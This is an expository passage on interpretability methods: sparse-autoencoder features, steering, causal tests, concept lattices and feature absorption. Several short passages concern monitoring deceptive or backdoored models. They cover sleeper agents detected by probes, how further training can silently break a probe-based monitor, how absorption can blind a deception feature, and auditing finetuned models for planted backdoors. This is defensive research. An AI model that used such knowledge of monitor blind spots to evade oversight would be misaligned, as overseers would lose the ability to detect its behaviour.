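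The "hair" feature may respond to a clear pattern of tokens even if its input score is zero. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that helps it write "hair" is most useful just before the word appears, and the tokens that activate the feature need not include "hair". Similarly, the inputs of Shone and Dunlap's neuron seemed unrelated until the researchers noticed that it promotes "John".

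Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering (changing a model's output by altering its activations) two to three times as effective. That figure compares their filtered results with earlier published results on the benchmark AxBench, which were already worse than their own unfiltered results. Compared with their unfiltered results, the strictest filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). Some of this gain may come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer, because the filter removes a concept along with its feature. The gain is still good evidence that a feature's activations alone are a poor guide to its effects.

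Checking the output has since become routine in some steering work. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then sets each feature to a fixed value and drops those that barely change the model's output probabilities. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. SAEs often split one concept among several features, so this is another case of units sharing a role.

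### Matching the evidence to the claim

A monitor that reads a unit to raise an alarm needs the unit to classify correctly the inputs the monitor will receive. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, regardless of whether the model itself used the direction.

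Whether the network uses a direction could matter to a monitor that reads it if someone trains the model further. Training can remove or alter an unused direction without hurting the network's performance, and the monitor would then fail while the behaviour it was meant to detect continued. Evidence that the network relies on the direction gives some reason to expect the monitor to last, though other units may be able to take over the direction's role.

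Steering depends on a unit's effect on the output, so a feature that promotes the right text is useful even if nobody can say what activates it. Explaining how a network reached its answer requires knowing both what activates the unit and how the unit affects the output. For example, to tell a clinician that a model predicted pneumonia because it detected an opacity, we need to show that the unit tracks opacities and that the prediction depends on the unit.

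A failed causal test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after removing information doesn't prove that the network didn't use it, because another pathway may preserve the behaviour. The test inputs may also not require the concept. For example, removing the bed unit would probably look harmless in a test that used only pictures of waterfalls.

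### Causal tests on limited data

A successful causal test shows that the network uses the unit, but not necessarily as the concept on the label. Necessity and sufficiency scores are averages over the inputs the researcher chose. Huang and colleagues make this limit explicit by defining a causal claim to cover only inputs made from a particular template. A neuron that passes the test on "The year after 2023 is" may play no part when the model answers a question about the date of a battle.

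Confounded data cause a worse problem because they can make an intervention confirm the wrong label. The neuron labelled "lung opacity" really responds to a hospital's markings, but the test won't reveal this if every film with an opacity in the researcher's collection is marked and no clear film is. The researcher records the neuron's value on a film with an opacity and inserts it while the model reads a clear one. The prediction changes to pneumonia for every such pair, as the label implies, so the label gets a perfect score on the causal test.

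The labels "opacity" and "hospital marking" predict the same results. To distinguish them, the researcher has to record the neuron's value on a marked film of a healthy chest, then insert that value while the network processes an unmarked film of a healthy chest. The prediction should stay at healthy if the neuron tracks opacities and change to pneumonia if it tracks markings.

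## Discovering concepts with each criterion

Researchers test a unit for a concept that somebody has already named, such as "lung opacity" or "tree". They also hope to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a pattern in scans that doctors have missed. No labels exist for such a concept, so they cannot use precision and recall to find it.

### Inputs outside every known region

Suppose a network's users have a neuron combination for each of ten kinds of object, and then see a picture of an eleventh kind. If the picture falls inside the region for "chain saw", they will label it a chain saw and not realize it is new. Separation doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how far a region extends where there are no data. If all ten regions fit tightly, as approximation requires, the picture is more likely to fall outside them all, which gives users a reason to treat it as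 new.

A single region that includes too much can prevent new concepts from being discovered. Even if each of the ten regions wrongly includes only 2% of the new pictures, up to 20% of them will get an old label. A unit that is always active detects its concept, but it would also give every new picture an old label, so none would look new.

An input outside every region may belong to a new concept, but it may also be random static or a dog of a breed missing from the data. Fitting the dog region very tightly to the known dogs makes the latter mistake more likely. Approximation therefore yields only candidates, and someone still has to check whether they have anything in common.

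### A class left out of training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an SAE's features can pick out a concept that its training data lacked. They trained SAEs on Imagenette without the tench pictures, then put them back and looked for the neurons that matched them best.

| SAE | Best F1, tench in training | Best F1, tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When the training data included tench, a single Top-K neuron scored 0.98. Without tench, the best result came from combining neurons trained on the other nine classes. The ReLU result had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so nearly every picture in the region showed a tench, but the region left out about four in ten tench pictures. The approximation errors for the other classes changed by at most 0.012.

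In a hypothetical example, one feature might be active on things that people hold in both hands and another on wet, shiny surfaces. Few pictures except those of anglers with their catch would activate both. Requiring both features to be active would miss an angler who had put the fish down on dry grass, which would lower recall but leave precision high.

The result is promising, but the experiment was easier than a real discovery because the researchers used the tench labels to choose the neurons. Also, tench was withheld only from the SAE. The image model that supplied the activation vectors, DINOv3, was the same in both conditions, and tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in its activation space. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a concept may be novel if its score is low while the scores of other concepts stay high, but computing that score also requires labels. Without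 labels, a researcher would have to notice that a group of pictures shares a combination of active neurons, and a concept lattice lists such groups.

### Building a concept lattice

A concept lattice orders the regions that a fixed set of neurons can pick out, from broad to narrow. Here is a table of four pictures and three neurons:

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | active | active | |
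| wolf | active | active | |
| cat | active | | active |
| car | | | active |

The only neurons active on the dog are A and B, and the only pictures that activate both are the dog and the wolf. These neurons therefore cannot pick out the dog alone. Starting from the wolf leads to the same two pictures, so the neurons merge the two concepts.

Only the cat activates both A and C, so selecting the pictures that activate both units returns just the cat. This works even though the dog and the wolf also activate A, and the car also activates C.

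For any group of inputs S, let f(S) be the set of neurons that are active on all of S. For any set of neurons M, let g(M) be the set of inputs that activate all of M. The region g(f(S)) is the closure of S, the smallest region containing S that the neurons can pick out. S passes the closure test if

g(f(S)) = S

Adding inputs to S can only shorten f(S), the list of shared neurons, and adding neurons to M can only shrink g(M), the shared region. S therefore lies inside g(M) exactly when every neuron in M is in f(S).

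The test combines two of the criteria. The neurons in f(S) are those that detect S, and S passes if together they also separate it from the other inputs. Unlike the theorems on convex hulls, which are about neurons that could exist, closure is about the neurons that training has produced. Closure covers only the inputs in the table, so approximation has to be tested separately.

Of the 16 possible groups of these four pictures, six pass:

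| Region | Neurons active on all of it | Human name |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf, cat, car | none | everything |
| dog, wolf, cat | A | animal |
| cat, car | C | none |
| dog, wolf | A and B | canine |
| cat | A and C | cat |
| no picture | A, B and C | none |

"Cat" lies inside "animal" and also inside the region with the cat and the car, so the ordering is not a tree. The neurons that two regions share define the region just above them. For example, "canine" and "cat" share neuron A, which defines "animal". A search for unnamed concepts would find the region with the cat and the car, since the neurons distinguish it and English has no word for it.

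A lattice over d neurons can have up to 2^d regions. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) applies the same construction to classes and their attributes. Its lattice for 50 animal classes with 85 attributes has 64,315 regions, while its lattice for another dataset, with 100 classes and 700 attributes, has only 915, so the size depends heavily on how the attributes overlap. A full list of regions for an SAE with 65,000 neurons would probably be unmanageable, so Zhang and colleagues look up particular concepts and neurons instead.

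### Why the best unit may need another label

Suppose the table represents 10 pictures of dogs, 30 of wolves, 10 of cats and 10 of cars. Neuron B is the best single neuron for "dog", with a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. Neuron A has an F1 of 0.33 and neuron C has an F1 of zero. But if the four names are the only labels available, the best label for B is "wolf", with an F1 of 0.86. Both searches are correct, and they disagree because none of the neurons responds differently to dogs and wolves.

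Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data with twelve partly overlapping clusters to measure how often the best neuron for one cluster has a different cluster as its best label. For clusters whose closure contained another whole cluster, this happened in 83% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 80% with Top-K SAEs. For clusters that lay inside another's closure and had no whole cluster inside their own, it happened in 2.5% and 4.8% of cases. In 70–74% of the mismatches, the wrong label was the cluster with the largest share of its points inside the closure, so someone who has computed the closure can often predict which wrong label a unit will get.

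The same data show that a lattice can make clusters look hierarchical when they are not. None of the clusters was a kind of any other, but the closures of inner clusters included 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the closures of outer clusters included 70–73% of the neighbouring clusters further in. From the lattice alone, the inner clusters would look like broader categories, but this pattern comes from where the neurons' boundaries lie.

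### Letters and prefixes in Gemma-2-2B

The study of Gemma-2-2B applied these ideas to a real language model, using 36 SAEs and 168,964 tokens. The concepts were the 26 letters, and pairing each letter with each SAE gives 936 cases.

Exact closure is of little use here because hardly any neuron is active on every token that begins with a given letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a neuron as covering a concept if it was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. But the intersection of all the covering neurons may not cover the concept. If three neurons each miss a different fifth of a letter's tokens, only two fifths of the tokens activate all three. The intersection contained fewer than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 84% with Top-K SAEs. They switched to the smallest cover, which is the covering neuron with the smallest region.

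In only 5% of cases, at least 70% of the tokens in the smallest region covering a letter began with that letter. Choosing the neuron with the highest F1 instead gave the same 5%. 61% of cases passed a weaker test, label-closedness, which requires only that the region not cover any other letter on the list. A region with 40% of the tokens of every other letter would pass. Only 50 of the 570 cases that passed matched their letter. The full vocabulary list showed that the neurons mostly tracked the letter near the start of a token, and label-closedness does not distinguish this from tokens that begin with the letter.

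The smallest covers also rarely preserved human hierarchies. Every token that begins with "tw" begins with "t", so the smallest cover for "tw" should lie inside the one for "t". Across 58,104 nested pairs of this and similar kinds, the narrower concept's cover lay inside the broader concept's in only 0.8%. In 39%, both concepts had the same smallest cover. In another 29%, neither cover lay inside the other, and in most of the rest the broader concept had no usable cover.

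The prefix "tw" shows how nesting gets lost. In one SAE, the neuron for "w" was active on most tokens that begin with "tw", because "w" is near the start. It was active on 5,138 tokens in total, compared with 10,347 for the "t" neuron, so the smallest cover for "tw" was the "w" neuron. The small size of the concepts doesn't fully explain the lost nesting, because replacing the prefixes with random subsets of the same size reduced the share of pairs without nesting from 27% to 1.4%. Nesting also failed for categories based on meaning. Days of the week had their own neurons, but these were usually outside the smallest cover for "time".

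Starting from the neurons gave better results. For each neuron, the researchers found the smallest other neuron that was active on at least 70% of the first neuron's tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for each of the two. The researchers counted a pair as a real hierarchy if, on held-out tokens, the broader neuron's rule accepted the narrower neuron's tokens and the narrower neuron's rule rejected the broader neuron's other tokens. For example, neurons for Reuters and CNN were paired with a broader neuron for news media.

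| Share of tokens that activate the broader neuron | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

No pair passed when the researchers swapped the broader neuron for another of the same size. The 70% figure is good evidence that some SAE hierarchies are real, though with only 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The figure also applies only to a minority of cases, because in 87% of cases where one neuron lay inside another, the smallest neuron above it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

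### New concepts from intersections

Two neurons together can pick out a set of tokens that neither isolates alone. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of neurons that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. A rule written by Haiku described the tokens that activated both neurons with an F1 above 0.7 for 37 pairs (31%). Rules for the tokens that activated one neuron but not the other reached that level in only 1–4% of cases.

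According to Haiku, 14 of the 37 intersections were what one would expect from the two neurons. For example, one neuron was active on names such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", another on words such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Another 16 captured part of what the two neurons had in common. The remaining seven seemed new, because Haiku found no connection between the neurons. For instance, a neuron for forms of "add" and a neuron for verbs of arranging and sorting were both active on verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete.

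"New" may be too strong a word for that case. Programmers add to, sort and delete from lists, and a person might have seen the link between the neurons immediately. Haiku's judgement was also a poor guide elsewhere, as it rated the intersection as capturing what the neurons shared for 38% of the well-described intersections and 37% of the others.

Six of the 120 intersections had no describable pattern, even when the neurons were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Frequent co-activation is therefore not enough to establish a concept.

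The scores also overstate how closely the well-described intersections matched their descriptions, because they again came from balanced samples, which favour broad rules. When the researchers collected the tokens that each rule accepted, the intersection contained on average only 41% of them, and the average F1 was 0.39. One intersection had the description "farming terms", but the smallest cover for farming terms was a neuron for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns. The rules seem to describe the general subject of an intersection but not exactly which tokens belong to it.

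### Feature absorption

A broad SAE feature sometimes fails to activate on a narrower case that it should include, which is called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may be active on "sun" and "salt" but not on "stasis", where a feature for "st" is active instead.

The usual explanation for feature absorption is that it lets an SAE use one fewer active feature. When the SAE reconstructs the activation vector for "stasis", the direction that the "st" feature adds may already contain the part that stands for "s", which makes the "s" feature redundant. Training favours sparse reconstructions, so the SAE learns to leave the "s" feature off. On this account, the narrower feature has absorbed part of the broader one.

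Zhang and colleagues studied a Top-K SAE with 4,096 neurons, 40 of them active on each token. Its neuron for "s" missed 682 test tokens that begin with "s". Other neurons had absorbed 486 of these, including 306 absorbed by a single neuron. But only 56% of the tokens that activated that neuron began with "s". The rest, such as "isStatic" and "RestController", had "st" later in the token. The neuron responded to "st" anywhere in a token, which overlaps with "begins with s" but is not a special case of it.

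Across all the SAEs, they found 7,067 absorbing neurons, none of which had a region inside the broader neuron's region. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts rather than a relation between parent and child. The lack of nested regions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an absorbing neuron is by definition active on tokens where the broader neuron is inactive. Even a perfect "st" neuron's region would therefore tend to lie outside the broader neuron's. Stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing neurons' tokens didn't begin with the letter, while the usual account implies that almost none would.

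Allowing more neurons to be active reduces absorption but makes the neurons less specific. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 neurons, the broad neuron was active on 41% of the tokens that activated a narrower one at K = 40, 91% at K = 160, and 99% at K = 640. At K = 640, however, the main neuron for a letter was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, and its average precision had fallen to 0.16.

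Absorption matters to anyone who relies on a single broad feature because the misses are systematic. If an SAE had one feature for deception and another for flattery, the deception feature might stay inactive on deceptive flattery, and a monitor that used only that feature would miss the whole category. Testing on a random sample with few examples of flattery would barely reveal the problem. Only 19% of the tokens missed by the letters' smallest covers had been absorbed, however, so misses have other causes too.

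### Units that match no human word

Most regions in a lattice have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should expect this because people and machines have different concepts. They propose neologisms, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good neologism is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word for response length and another for response diversity, then used these words to control it.

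People already understand length and diversity, so the demonstration supports the idea of teaching a model a new word much more than the harder idea of learning a concept from a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest unnamed lattice regions as candidates for new words, but the meaningless intersections show that not every region merits one.

Cammarata would need few new words to describe neurons. Cammarata estimates that 90% of language-model neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this view, even the neuron for cat faces and car fronts has a single meaning, because it detects a shape common to both. Cammarata disagrees with Hewitt and colleagues less than it seems, because "a shape common to cat faces and car fronts" is a description in ordinary English, although no single word has that meaning. A new word is necessary only if no reasonably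 short phrase predicts when the unit is active.

It is unclear how often such a phrase exists. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the Gemma SAEs, by contrast, Haiku found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen neurons, but only 26% of the neurons had a rule with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75 on held-out tokens.

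Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. One used random text, which is easy to reject, while Zhang and colleagues chose inactive tokens that matched the active ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words. They also counted every positive activation, however weak, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise for strong ones. One test used neurons from the model and the other used SAE features, but because the methods also differed, we can't tell from the two figures which kind of unit is easier to name.

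Anthropic's work on the neuron basis supports Cammarata on one point. The name of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap described is obvious from what it promotes, so a different kind of evidence may be enough to name some units that seem to need a new word.

Naming individual neurons may still not make a model understandable, because explaining a single prediction could involve a very large number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is not evidence against the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

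### Checking a discovered concept without labels

Defining a discovered concept as the unit's own activation region guarantees a perfect match, so the match is uninformative. It can be tested only once someone has described the region in words. The description will then apply to some new inputs and not others, and the unit may not activate on the same ones.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in three ways. First, a model used the description to predict which passages activate a neuron. Second, a model simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Removing the neuron made the language model's predictions worse, and for strong activations, substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. Third, a model wrote new text from the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

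Like scores based on generated pictures, the writing test can't show that a description is too narrow. Prediction can, but only if the test passages include a realistic proportion of text that activates the neuron without fitting the description. The simulation test also gives more weight to activations that matter to the model, so it checks part of the neuron's role as well as its label.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a rule leads back to the neuron it describes. They treated the tokens that the rule accepts as a new concept and looked for its smallest cover. This search returned the original neuron for 46% of the rules written about single neurons. A failure doesn't always mean that the rule is bad, because the result depends on how one chooses the neuron. For rules about the letters' neurons, the rate was 26% with the smallest cover and 66% with the best F1.

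These checks replace human labels with a language model's judgements, so they work only for concepts the model can express and recognise. If the same model writes a rule and applies it, a misunderstanding can affect both steps and go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found that Haiku tended to generalise too far from conspicuous tokens, and checked its claims against direct counts where they could. Training a second SAE from a different random start to see whether a similar region appears would also help, since their synthetic results varied considerably between starts.

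One can also ask whether a discovered unit is useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. The results show that labels are not needed to choose neurons for a familiar category such as harmful text, although labels were still needed to measure how well the neurons worked.

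Their auditing experiments are closer to discovery. They compared the neurons of a finetuned model with those of the original and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, that had been deliberately trained into the model. Because the planted behaviour is known, the experimenter can count how often the search succeeds without anyone labelling individual neurons. A method that often misses planted behaviours is unlikely to find subtler ones that arose on their own. A method that finds them may still miss concepts the model learned gradually from all of its training data, because finetuning on one narrow behaviour may leave a clearer trace.
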